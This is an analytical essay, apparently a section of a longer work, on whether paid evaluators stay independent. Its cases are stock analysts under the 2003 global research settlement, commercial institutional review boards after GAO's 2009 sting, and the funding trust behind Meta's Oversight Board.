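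Firms outside the settlement had a weaker wall. In May 2002, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, then the two industry regulators, adopted rules that stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and stopped firms from paying analysts for specific deals. Amendments in 2003 and 2005 kept analysts out of pitches and roadshows and banned retaliation for critical research on a client. These rules covered the whole industry, including the settlement banks, so researchers could compare banks under the industry rules alone with banks also under the settlement.

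### What happened to the recommendations

Analysts became less optimistic, but the reforms can't account for all of the change. The ratio of buy to sell recommendations peaked at 35 to 1 in 2000 and fell to 3 to 1 by June 2003, according to work by Brad Barber and colleagues that GAO reviews. The decline started in mid-2000, as share prices were falling and almost two years before the first new rule. However, the settlement banks' buy recommendations fell more sharply than others' after the 2002 rules.

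*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) examined the part of analysts' optimism that came from banking ties by comparing recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the first period, analysts at a bank that had recently underwritten a company's shares were more likely than others to recommend buying them. That difference disappeared in the second period, but these analysts were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. In an earlier version of the paper, Kadan and colleagues wrote that the rules had "partially achieved" their goal.

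We would expect that pattern if analysts were avoiding the offence regulators were looking for. An unjustified "buy" on a client had become risky, but a "hold" on a client that deserved a "sell" attracted little notice. The study can't isolate the settlement's effect, though, because its second period starts seven months before the settlement was signed and the industry rules were already in force.

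Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, came closer by separating the 12 banks in the settlement from the rest. They compared each recommendation from 1998 to 2009 with the median for the same share, and tested whether analysts were more optimistic when their bank had a relationship with the company, through share issues, bond issues or merger advice. Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks favoured clients. Afterwards the bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks but stayed strong at the others, where analysts still gave clients more positive and fewer negative ratings.

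The remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts hired before the settlement. Analysts hired afterwards showed none, and by the end of 2009 the bias had disappeared. In her own summary of the study, Larocque takes this as a sign that culture, hiring or training had changed. At the other banks, both groups were biased throughout.

A bank can also favour its clients in ways ordinary ratings do not capture. Since the settlement, many analysts have named "top picks", the shares they feel surest about. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Who Benefits from Analyst Top Picks?* that top picks were more likely to be banking clients, but were worth more to investors than ordinary buy recommendations. A tilt towards clients therefore does not prove that the advice was bad, but they also found that the bad top picks were more likely to have served the bank's strategy.

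### The wall, the penalties or the court order

Corwin and colleagues' comparison shows fairly clearly that industry rules alone did little. The large banks outside the settlement were under rules that barred bankers from supervising analysts and soon barred analysts from pitches, but their bias continued. Larocque credits the investigation and punishment of the 12, which raised the expected cost of publishing biased research (L and q in the earlier arithmetic).

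That may be right, but the 12 banks got a stricter wall, large fines, outside monitors and a court order all at once, and they were also famous firms that reporters were now watching. The regulators did not choose them at random. The industry's wall was looser than theirs on conversations between bankers and analysts, but it banned retaliation and promises of favourable research, which the settlement did not cover.

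Analysts who had lived through the scandal reacted less strongly than new recruits. If fear of another fine had been the only cause, they should have reacted at least as strongly. This suggests that habits formed under the old pay system outlasted it, and that the banks lost their bias partly by replacing people. The difference fits a lasting change in how the banks ran research better than a brief scare, though it can't show whether managers would have made that change without the fines and the court behind them.

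In March 2010, at the banks' request, the court removed several terms from the settlement because the industry's rules by then had comparable ones. According to Posner, the removed terms included the bans on banking input into analysts' pay and on analysts helping to solicit business. The court kept the requirements for physical separation and chaperones, and refused to let bankers ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone.

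In April, the retailer Toys R Us invited ten firms to compete for a role in selling its shares to the public. It asked each firm's analyst to present separately to its managers and owners on 5 May, to check that the analyst's view of the company's value matched the bankers'. FINRA, the regulator formed in 2007 when NASD merged with the exchange's regulatory arm, found that all ten firms sent their analysts and offered favourable research, openly or by implication, in return for a role. A Citigroup analyst remarked, "I so want the bank to get this deal!" (Kell, 2014, *Ten banks fined $43.5 million over Toys 'R' Us IPO conflicts*).

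In December 2014, FINRA fined the ten firms between $2.5 million and $5 million each, and they settled without admitting or denying the charges. Seven of them were settlement banks. Toys R Us had already abandoned the share sale.

In this case, the company pressured the analysts directly by questioning them, so the bankers did not need to. Every firm knew that its analyst's performance would count in the competition. A wall between research and banking can't prevent such pressure unless it also bars analysts from meeting the prospective client during the competition. The industry's ban on soliciting business was meant to do that, but all ten firms broke it. Six also lacked adequate procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches.

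Citigroup paid only $5 million, and not until four and a half years after the meeting, whereas its securities arm had agreed to pay $400 million in 2003. A bank that expected a $5 million fine would have had little reason to give up a promising client. Still, the case does not show that analysts at the settlement banks had become biased again in their published ratings. Corwin and colleagues' data end in 2009, just before the court loosened the terms.

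### Companies that shut out their critics

A company can also punish an analyst without going through the bank, so rules about bankers don't prevent it. Managers have information that helps analysts forecast earnings, and they can limit an analyst's access to it. University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006) lists ways they can do this, including barring the analyst from meetings, canceling appointments, not returning calls and refusing to take the analyst's questions.

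Researchers rarely see such snubs directly, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006) looked for their effects in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*. They reasoned that if managers told friendly analysts more, those analysts' earnings forecasts should improve more than other analysts' forecasts. They tested this on roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002. Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations later improved more in accuracy than those who issued less favourable ones.

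The advantage appeared only in the years before October 2000, when the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure took effect. The rule bars listed companies from giving important inside information only to chosen analysts, so a manager's private favour to a friend is worth less. The result is encouraging, but the data cover less than two years under the rule, so a smaller advantage in that period could have gone undetected.

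Favouritism continued in the public calls on which companies discuss their earnings. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (Mayew, 2008) used transcripts of American calls from 2002 to 2005, all after the new rule. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get a question in. Analysts who downgraded a company lost access on later calls, but only if they were not prestigious, perhaps because managers did not want to be seen snubbing prestigious analysts or needed their attention. A transcript shows who spoke but not who tried to, so some of the gap may reflect critics who had lost interest in the company.

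Companies can be very selective about which analysts take part in their conference calls. On one call in April 2007, the packaging company Sealed Air let only a few of the 11 analysts who covered it take part, according to *Playing Favorites* (2025). *Casting Conference Calls* found that companies that called disproportionately on bullish analysts later had more bad earnings surprises and more often had to correct their accounts. A trading strategy based on this pattern earned up to 149 basis points a month, or almost 18% a year. The study found similar results in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. These companies seem to have avoided critics when they had something to hide, which is when an outside evaluation would be most useful.

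Access to managers is still valuable to analysts who have it. Markov and Subasi (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied brokers that host conferences where company managers meet investors. Analysts whose broker had hosted a company forecast its earnings more accurately than analysts at other brokers, and their recommendation changes moved its share price more. These analysts could therefore lose an advantage if the company stops attending. A stock analyst who loses access can still work from published accounts, but an outside tester of an unreleased AI model has no equivalent public source.

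### The end of the settlement

The settlement's drafters expected general rules to replace it one day. In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which revised the industry's research rules. The settlement banks cited this rule when they asked the court in June and December 2025 to end the remaining terms. The SEC consented on 5 December and said it believed the change was in the public interest, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). On 16 December Judge Jennifer Rochon granted Morgan Stanley's request to terminate the remaining provisions, according to NYU's database of securities enforcement cases. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, writes in *Time to Move On* that the court has approved the modifications to the settlement.

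The order ended the requirement for chaperones at the banks it released, along with the rest of the wall that the court had kept in 2010. Rule 2241 is now the main separation between research and banking there, and Cook argues that it is enough. The rule bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. It also bars analysts from soliciting banking business and requires firms to have barriers that shield analysts from bankers. It covers more than 250 firms besides the settlement banks. In some respects it goes further than the settlement did, such as by banning firms from giving their research to selected customers first and by covering conflicts unrelated to banking.

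Supporters also thought some of the old terms were pointless. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks complained that a banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, or listen silently while an analyst spoke to a company's managers. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda blamed the settlement and later regulation for a fall in research on small and medium-sized companies. He did not estimate the settlement's share of the fall, and he also complained of European rules that affect American research. Cook himself attributes the decline to "a variety of factors".

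Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, attacked the decision in The Wall Street Journal, focusing on the loss of the chaperones. Rule 2241 lets each firm decide when a conversation needs a chaperone. That makes sense for a request for dial-in details, but it leaves the decision to a bank that may want the deal. An exemption for routine contacts would have covered the banks' examples with much less risk.

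In 2012, GAO had pointed out that investors got different protection depending on which firm wrote the research. It recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the settlement's remaining terms to the whole industry, and the SEC agreed. The 2025 decision removed the difference by releasing the settlement banks instead.

Cook's strongest example is the Toys R Us case. He argues that the settlement did not prevent misconduct at the banks it covered, and that FINRA punished that misconduct under its own rules. But the settlement's ban on soliciting business had been removed from the court order in March 2010, weeks before the pitches began. The case is a poor test of the full settlement, and it counts even more against relying on the industry rule, which all ten firms broke. Cook also notes that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. This could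 mean that the settlement's terms were redundant or that the banks were obeying them.

Corwin and colleagues' findings count against the release, though not decisively. The bias persisted at other banks under industry rules that Rule 2241, which is stricter, later replaced. The study ends six years before Rule 2241 took effect, so it can't show whether the new rule works better. The settlement banks' good behaviour under Rule 2241 doesn't show that the rule was enough either, because they also had to follow the remaining court terms until December 2025.

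Neither side used evidence from 2026, because both made their arguments around the time of the court's order. The order made it possible for researchers to test those arguments by repeating the comparison between analysts with and without a client relationship, using recommendations from 2026 onwards and firms that were never in the settlement as a control group. If favouritism returned only at the released banks, that would mean the settlement had prevented favouritism that Rule 2241 does not.

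## Ethics boards paid by the companies whose studies they review

Before a company can test a new drug or medical device on people in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires an institutional review board (IRB) to approve the study. In 1974, Congress required such boards for federally funded research, two years after the press revealed that government researchers had left Black men in the Tuskegee study without penicillin for their syphilis. A board has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. It must be satisfied that the researchers have kept risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefit, and that volunteers will understand what they are agreeing to.

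Most boards belong to universities or hospitals, but commercial boards belong to no research institution and charge a fee for each review. Officials call them "independent". GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) explains that the word means only that they are separate from the organisations that conduct or sponsor research. Their income still comes from those organisations. The oldest, Western IRB, dates from 1968, and others followed after 1981, when the FDA began to require review of research outside institutions, such as in doctors' private offices.

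Unlike a stock analyst, a review board has a veto, because a trial can't begin without its approval. An adverse finding is either a rejection or a demand for changes that delays the trial. Outsiders rarely learn of either. Steven Joffe, a bioethicist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do we need IRBs for IRBs?* (2016), called the boards "black boxes" that keep no public record of their decisions or deliberations.

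### One protocol, from submission to approval

Suppose a company wants to test a drug at 20 clinics. The company, or a contract research firm that runs the trial for it, picks a board and sends it the protocol (the study plan), the consent form and the researchers' credentials. Because the drug is experimental, a majority of the board, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to discuss it. The board then approves the protocol, asks for changes or rejects it. After approval, the clinics can recruit volunteers. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year, and the researchers must report changes and unexpected problems.

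The sponsor can shop for a lenient board at two points. Before submitting, it can choose a board known for quick, undemanding reviews. If the board asks hard questions, the sponsor can withdraw the protocol and submit it to another board. In the debate *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006), Trudo Lemmens and Carl Elliott complained that American and Canadian rules did nothing to prevent this.

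A sponsor that shops among boards can get a dangerous protocol approved even if most boards are strict, because it needs only one approval. If each board had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of approving a particular dangerous protocol, and the boards decided independently, a sponsor that tried five of them would have a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵). Fees and delay discourage repeated attempts.

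One board's approval can now also cover more sites. In the past, each of the 20 clinics might have needed approval from its own board, so a lenient board could approve only one site. Since 2020, the federal health department (HHS) has required a single board for much of the multi-site research it supports, and in 2022 the FDA proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates. Using a single board avoids a lot of duplicated work but makes the choice of board far more important.

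### The undercover test of 2009

Congress asked GAO to test the system. According to BioWorld, Bart Stupak, who chaired the investigating subcommittee, wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping". *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO's investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox as its only premises. Its product, a device to help women heal after surgery, matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators wrote a vague protocol, forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher, and sent everything to three commercial boards.

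Two of the boards asked for so much that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and an employee later called the protocol "junk". The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. A member of that board said the proposal was the riskiest he had seen there and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

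The third board, which ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identifies as Coast IRB of Colorado, approved the protocol unanimously. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Coast therefore did not assess the risk further, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. It also never saw the animal results. It mainly asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe".

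GAO also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!" HHS registered it through an online form without checking the details. A real company then sent the board a protocol for a trial involving invasive surgery and asked it to approve another clinic, and five more companies enquired. These companies were evidently willing to consider a board with no track record, though they may have believed it was competent as well as fast.

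Coast's chief executive told Congress that the sting was illegal and harmful (Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*, 2009). Coast also admitted that it had relied too much on its members' professional credentials. In April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter, and Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new volunteers into existing ones (FDA, *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*, 2009). Later that month it announced it was closing (CenterWatch, *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*).

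The test proved that a sponsor could find a board to approve a dangerous protocol within three attempts, but it can't show how common such boards were. GAO chose boards for their light initial paperwork, which may have favoured lax ones. Even in a random sample, one approval out of three would fit a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The three boards also may not have seen identical files, because Kutz mentions the false claim of FDA clearance only in connection with Coast.

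The test also does not show that fees were to blame. The two boards that refused the protocol were commercial too, and GAO tested no university board. All three boards accepted the forged CV and licence without question, which looks more like a weakness of the whole system than a favour to a client.

An earlier episode at Coast is better evidence of commercial pressure. The board had rejected a sponsor's advertisement for volunteers as coercive. Coast's chief executive at the time then appointed a new board member and told him to review the advertisement alone, under a fast-track procedure for which it did not qualify, according to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews*. The FDA sent Coast a warning letter and temporarily stopped it from using that procedure, as CenterWatch's *CWWeekly April 14th 2008 Issue* (2008) reported. Coast stayed in business until GAO exposed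 it a year later.

### GAO's review of 2023 and what followed

Commercial boards have grown since then. GAO counted about 2,300 active American boards in 2021, of which only 2% were independent. Yet the independent boards' share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure, because universities had shut down much of their research. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share. This leaves a sponsor with fewer boards to try, though the two companies can still compete for its business.

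Inspectors visit few boards. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research that HHS supports, averaged seven, or fewer than 1% of the boards under its supervision. OHRP's inspectors read 30 to 50 study files and sit in on a board meeting, whereas an FDA inspection samples at most three protocols. The FDA's warning and restriction letters most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures. Inspectors can tell from such records that a board met and voted, but they learn little about whether it understood the risks.

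GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well boards protect volunteers, and that no validated measure of this exists. Counting injuries would not be enough, because injuries also depend on chance and other factors unrelated to how carefully a board reviewed the trial.

Follow-up has been modest. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, the FDA found in 2024 that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. That low share is partly explained by how few independent boards there are. But a visit to a large commercial board counts the same as a visit to a small hospital's board, and three protocols are a tiny sample of a large board's work. The FDA now plans to inspect every independent board at least once every five years. In December 2025 it was still writing its new procedures,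 and OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its own improvements.

GAO also asked HHS to examine ways to measure boards' effectiveness. HHS consulted an advisory committee and held a public meeting of experts in October 2024. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new measure.

### Do fees corrupt the review?

Lemmens and the ethicist Benjamin Freedman had examined the conflict of interest in commercial review in *Ethics review for sale?* (2000). In the 2006 debate, Lemmens and Elliott argued that a commercial board has the same problem it is supposed to control, because its income depends on clients who profit from approval. They held that it is almost never possible to prove a member voted for money, and that this is why conflict-of-interest rules try to keep people out of positions where that could happen.

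Their examples came mostly from press investigations. A board owned by the wife of a vice president at SFBC, a contract research firm, had approved some of the firm's trials. Western IRB, while reviewing research for Johns Hopkins University, had reportedly reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor, using a panel of mostly substitute members.

Ezekiel Emanuel replied that these were anecdotes, and that universities have conflicts too. Their board members judge colleagues' work, and the university gains money, prestige and access to new drugs from the trials. Many academics also see board service as an unpaid burden. Later evidence supports his point about conflicts. GAO cites a 2015 survey of academic board members in which a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a protocol it affected.

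Emanuel's evidence that commercial boards perform as well as non-profit ones is weaker. He noted that OHRP had suspended research at several famous universities but had never suspended a for-profit board. But OHRP later told GAO that its authority over independent boards had been unclear until 2018. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board only in 2022, and found violations. Emanuel also contrasted hundreds of FDA warning letters to non-profit institutions with a single letter to a for-profit board, but he gave no rates, and there are far more non-profit boards.

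He named five large commercial boards that the critics had no data against. Two of them, Copernicus and Essex, soon drew criticism. Copernicus admitted at a 2008 hearing that it had not told the FDA about 83 notices of protocol violations in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek. Essex later received an FDA warning letter for approving another fictitious trial, according to Pink Sheet's *IRB Quality Concerns Take Center Stage After FDA Clamps Down On Coast*. These cases don't show that university boards would have done better.

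Defenders of commercial boards have stronger evidence on speed. Four independent boards told GAO that a first review took about a week, while three boards at universities or other institutions reported average times of three to eight weeks. Commercial boards meet more often, pay their members and employ more staff. Some of the extra time at universities goes into improving the study's design, which volunteers might welcome even if the sponsor does not.

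There are almost no direct comparisons of the quality of for-profit and non-profit boards. Emanuel wrote in 2006 that nobody had compared the two, and GAO's 2023 review did not compare their decisions. The closest figures come from FDA inspections. Between 2010 and 2021, 7% of inspections of independent boards found violations serious enough for official action, compared with 4% of inspections overall. The FDA doesn't choose which boards to inspect at random, and many of the violations concerned paperwork, so the gap is very weak evidence that commercial boards protect volunteers less well.

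The right to choose the board probably matters more than the fee. A university board that must review its own researchers' trials can charge for the work and still refuse a protocol without losing the customer. After a scandal over trials on asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe, the Swiss canton of Basel gave its approved boards exclusive jurisdiction, which stopped sponsors from shopping for a board there, and it approved no commercial boards. Emanuel proposed regional ethics organisations with no ties to the researchers. Both approaches take the choice of board away from the sponsor, as independent assignment does.

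### Safeguards at commercial boards

A flat fee, due whether the board approves or rejects the trial, removes any reward for approving that particular trial. The board still has an incentive to please the sponsor, which can take its next trial elsewhere.

Many boards separate their sales staff from their reviewers, though no federal rule requires it. Five of the six independent boards that GAO interviewed barred business staff from serving on the review board. Some companies also keep financial information from board members or forbid them to own shares. Like the wall inside an investment bank, this separation can protect reviewers from pressure by colleagues, but the client can still leave. It also depends on senior managers respecting it, and Coast's chief executive did not.

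The largest boards now have more than review fees at stake. WCG earns more from helping drug companies run trials than from reviewing them, according to a 2025 New York Times investigation that Swissinfo republished as *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*. This raises V in the earlier arithmetic, as consulting work does for an auditor. WCG says its commercial interests are separate from its ethics reviews, but it warned investors in 2021 that regulators might disagree.

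WCG is also partly owned by Novo Holdings, the parent of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. WCG reviewed 17 of Novo Nordisk's drug trials between 2012 and Novo Holdings' investment in late 2019, and at least 46 in the six years after. Novo Nordisk was testing the active ingredient of Ozempic for many new uses in those years, so the increase alone doesn't prove favouritism. The reviews are confidential, and the investigation did not identify one in which WCG was lenient. Three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms, which Advarra denied imposing.

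All the major independent boards are accredited. The accrediting body examines a board's policies and interviews its staff, but it does not audit board meetings or decisions. Officials at the FDA and OHRP told GAO that they knew of no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality. Inspections can lead to penalties, and the FDA restricted the work of eight boards over 12 years. The risk of exposure may also influence sponsors. Pink Sheet reported that after the FDA acted against Coast, sponsors gave more weight to quality when choosing a board. But nobody has shown that inspection, accreditation or separation from sales staff leads boards to make better decisions.

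Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence with mock protocols, which are made-up study proposals with known ethical flaws. They could send identical copies to random samples of commercial and university boards, then count how many flaws each board caught. GAO listed mock protocols among the methods HHS might consider. Repeated tests could also show whether boards with a particular safeguard catch more flaws than those without it, although other differences between the boards might explain the result.

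## Money placed in trust for Meta's Oversight Board

A commercial ethics board is paid for each protocol it reviews, so its income depends on being sent more of them. Meta funded its Oversight Board differently, paying several years of the Board's costs in advance into a trust from which it can't take the money back. The Board is a panel of outside experts who review the company's decisions to remove or leave up content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

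Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take the case to the Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. A committee of Board members chooses which cases to hear. The Board's decision on an individual post is binding. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, sometimes in longer opinions that Meta requests. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may refuse them. In its first five years the Board published more than 200 decisions, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*.

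### How the money reaches the Board

Under the trust agreement as amended in December 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025), a bank or trust company holds the money, and three to six individual trustees oversee it. The trust owns a company, which these trustees also manage. When the company needs funds, the trustees tell the bank or trust company to pay. The company holds the Board members' contracts and hires the staff, according to the June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025).

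Meta can't revoke the trust. It can swap the trust's assets for others of equal value, under a provision included for tax purposes. If the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. Meta would therefore recover nothing by closing the Board early.

Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years, and are renewed automatically if they have done their contractual duties. Removing a member requires a violation of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members, the managers' approval and the trustees' consent. The managers and trustees are the same people, so the last two steps are a weaker check than two separate groups would provide. But Meta has no vote at any stage, and it no longer chooses new members. This is better protection than Murdoch's editors had, since he nominated them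 and controlled their budgets.

The Board's charter also allows removal only for violations of the code of conduct, and forbids the trustees to remove members because of their decisions on content. But if the documents conflict, the trust agreement and the company's own agreement override the charter and the bylaws. The trust agreement requires only the trustees' consent for removal, so a member's security depends heavily on who the trustees are.

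### Meta's hold on the trustees

Meta appoints the trustees and picks their chair. It can also tell a trustee to resign without giving a reason, but only during certain periods, which have become much longer. Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the original agreement, gave Meta one six-month period for most trustees after every five years of service. Trustees now serve a two-year term and then successive three-year terms. Meta can dismiss them in the last six months of any term and again at the start of each successive one.

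The published text gives that second window as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently because someone changed six to twelve and left both numbers in. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee during half of a successive term (18 of 36 months), compared with about a tenth of the time under the 2019 agreement. The trustees accepted this amendment, since any amendment requires their agreement.

Each trustee earns at least $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, which is a reason to want another term. But the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court and a former dean of Yale Law School among the trustees. People like that have reputations to lose and could probably do without the job.

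### What Meta has paid and what it still has to decide

| When | Amount | Intended period |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | $130 million | About six years |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Further operations, with no fixed end date |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years |
| May 2026 | A top-up, reportedly of $13 million | To the end of 2028 |

These sums can't simply be added up, because it isn't clear whether the 2024 promise included money that Meta had already pledged in 2022.

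The agreement protects the money Meta has already paid but does not require Meta to pay more, except for certain insurance premiums. The trustees may recommend further funding, and Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". Meta also receives the trust's accounts every month, so it knows roughly when the money will run out.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. According to its sources, Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. Such a cut is hard to reconcile with the 2024 promise unless funding before the cut was well above $30 million a year.

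About eight weeks later, the Board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure operations through 2028. The Board did not disclose the amount, and the $13 million figure comes from Reuters, as heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* noted. At $30 million a year, $13 million would last a little over five months. The new money also did not change the end date, since Platformer had already reported that 2028 might be the last year of funding.

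The Board could look for other customers. Platformer reported that one option under discussion was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. The agreement now allows work on "one or more online platforms", which the 2019 version did not. But the trustees need Meta's consent to form a new company or to move the money to another trust, so Meta could stop paying and still prevent the Board from using the existing trust to replace Meta.

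### Donald Trump's suspension and the cross-check programme

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol, and then asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook had no basis in its own rules for making it indefinite. It gave the company six months to set a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension.

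The ruling went only partly against Facebook, because the Board supported its most controversial decision. Facebook had also hoped the Board would decide what to do next, but the Board declined and accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities. A panel that only wanted to please its funder would probably have given Facebook a final answer.

The case also showed how little control the Board had over information. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions were about whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. The Board recommended that Facebook investigate its contribution to the tensions before the riot. Facebook accepted this only in part and pointed to its research with outside academics on the 2020 election.

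Facebook had also told the Board too little about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before removal. It did not mention the programme when it referred the Trump case, and later told the Board that cross-check affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal, using documents from whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported in September 2021 that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The Board then said publicly that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming", and Facebook admitted its description had been misleading.

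At Facebook's request, the Board published an opinion on cross-check in December 2022. It found that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business than to protect human rights, which Meta had said was its aim. The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them at least in part.

This opinion is the best evidence that the Board would publish a finding that hurt its funder. Meta had added $150 million to its commitment five months earlier, so the Board's funding was secure when it wrote the opinion. But the advance payment did not make the Board less dependent on Meta for information. The investigation began with a leak. Meta has undertaken to give the Board the information it reasonably needs for a case, within legal and privacy limits, but the Board can't ask for records it doesn't know about.

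### Layoffs in 2024 and the policy changes of January 2025

In April 2024 the Board's management told employees to expect layoffs so that the Board could concentrate on its most important work. Nobody has shown that Meta ordered the cuts or was punishing the Board for a decision. But the protections against removal apply only to members, not to the staff who research the cases and draft much of the work, so a smaller budget can weaken the Board even if every member keeps their seat. In 2026, according to Platformer, the staff expected more layoffs.

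On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying outside organisations to fact-check posts in the United States and would loosen its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity. These were among the largest changes to its content policies since the Board began work. Meta had asked for the Board's opinion on cross-check, but it did not ask for one before making these changes, and the trust agreement did not require it to.

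The Board's first statement welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. By April the Board was much more critical. In a group of decisions, it said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily", outside its normal procedure, and had not disclosed what it had done beforehand, if anything, to assess their effects on human rights. It also recommended that Meta study the effectiveness of its replacement for fact-checking, a system in which users add notes to misleading posts, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025).

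The April criticism shows that the Board could still attack a policy that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had personally announced. But it came more than three months after the decision and did not reverse it. Later that year Meta asked the Board for advice on extending user notes to other countries. The Board could influence that extension, but it had no say in whether Meta adopted the policy. Jan Penfrat, a digital rights campaigner quoted in Dawn, argued that effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work.

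### Overturned decisions and adopted advice

In 2021 the Board overturned Meta in 14 of its 20 decisions, or 70%. In 2023 it issued more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them.

These rates don't show what share of Meta's decisions were wrong, because the Board received more than a million appeals in 2021 and chose a tiny number that looked important or doubtful. They are also a poor measure of independence. Meta reviews each shortlisted case again and often admits a mistake, as it did in 51 of the 130 cases shortlisted in 2021. Since 2023 the Board has published short "summary decisions" on some of these cases, and each one counts as overturning Meta's original decision even though Meta had already admitted its mistake.

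Losing a case about one post also does Meta very little harm, so a Board that feared its funder could overturn hundreds of such decisions and still avoid the few questions that affect Meta's revenue or political position. A better test would be to give outside experts the same case files and see whether the Board was more lenient than they were when the stakes for Meta were high. Researchers could also check whether the Board's criticism softens in the months before Meta decides on new funding.

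The Board's recommendations could cost Meta more money, because they concern rules that apply to everyone. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the share implemented as about 75%.

The 75% figure can overstate the Board's influence because it gives a clearer error message the same weight as a change to how Meta treats politicians. Progress can also be slow. An appendix to Meta's report covers 89 recommendations, of which Meta classed 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long term, with no further updates planned on the other two. These 89 are only part of the total, so the appendix doesn't contradict the 75% figure.

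### Did the trust work?

Supporters of the trust can point out that Meta kept funding the Board after it criticised the company. The Board criticised Facebook over Trump and cross-check, and Meta then added $150 million. After the Board published its harshest opinion, Meta promised in 2024 to provide at least three more years of funding. In 2025 the Board attacked one of Zuckerberg's own policies, and in 2026 Meta paid again, despite what MediaPost calls the Board's recent criticism. Throughout, Meta could neither take back what it had paid nor dismiss a member. Few evaluators have published so many adverse findings about the company that funds them. Carozza's claim that no other company in the industry has accepted this much independent public scrutiny is fair, although he made it while thanking Meta for the money.

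This record is strongest for the years when the Board had plenty of money. In the earlier arithmetic, paying in advance removes the money already in the trust from V, the value of future business, but V still includes everything the evaluator hopes to receive later. A Board with six years of funding can treat the next payment as a distant problem, but when only two years are left, its trustees have to negotiate with Meta while its members are judging Meta's policies. Platformer described such negotiations in April 2026 and reported that Meta had recently been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

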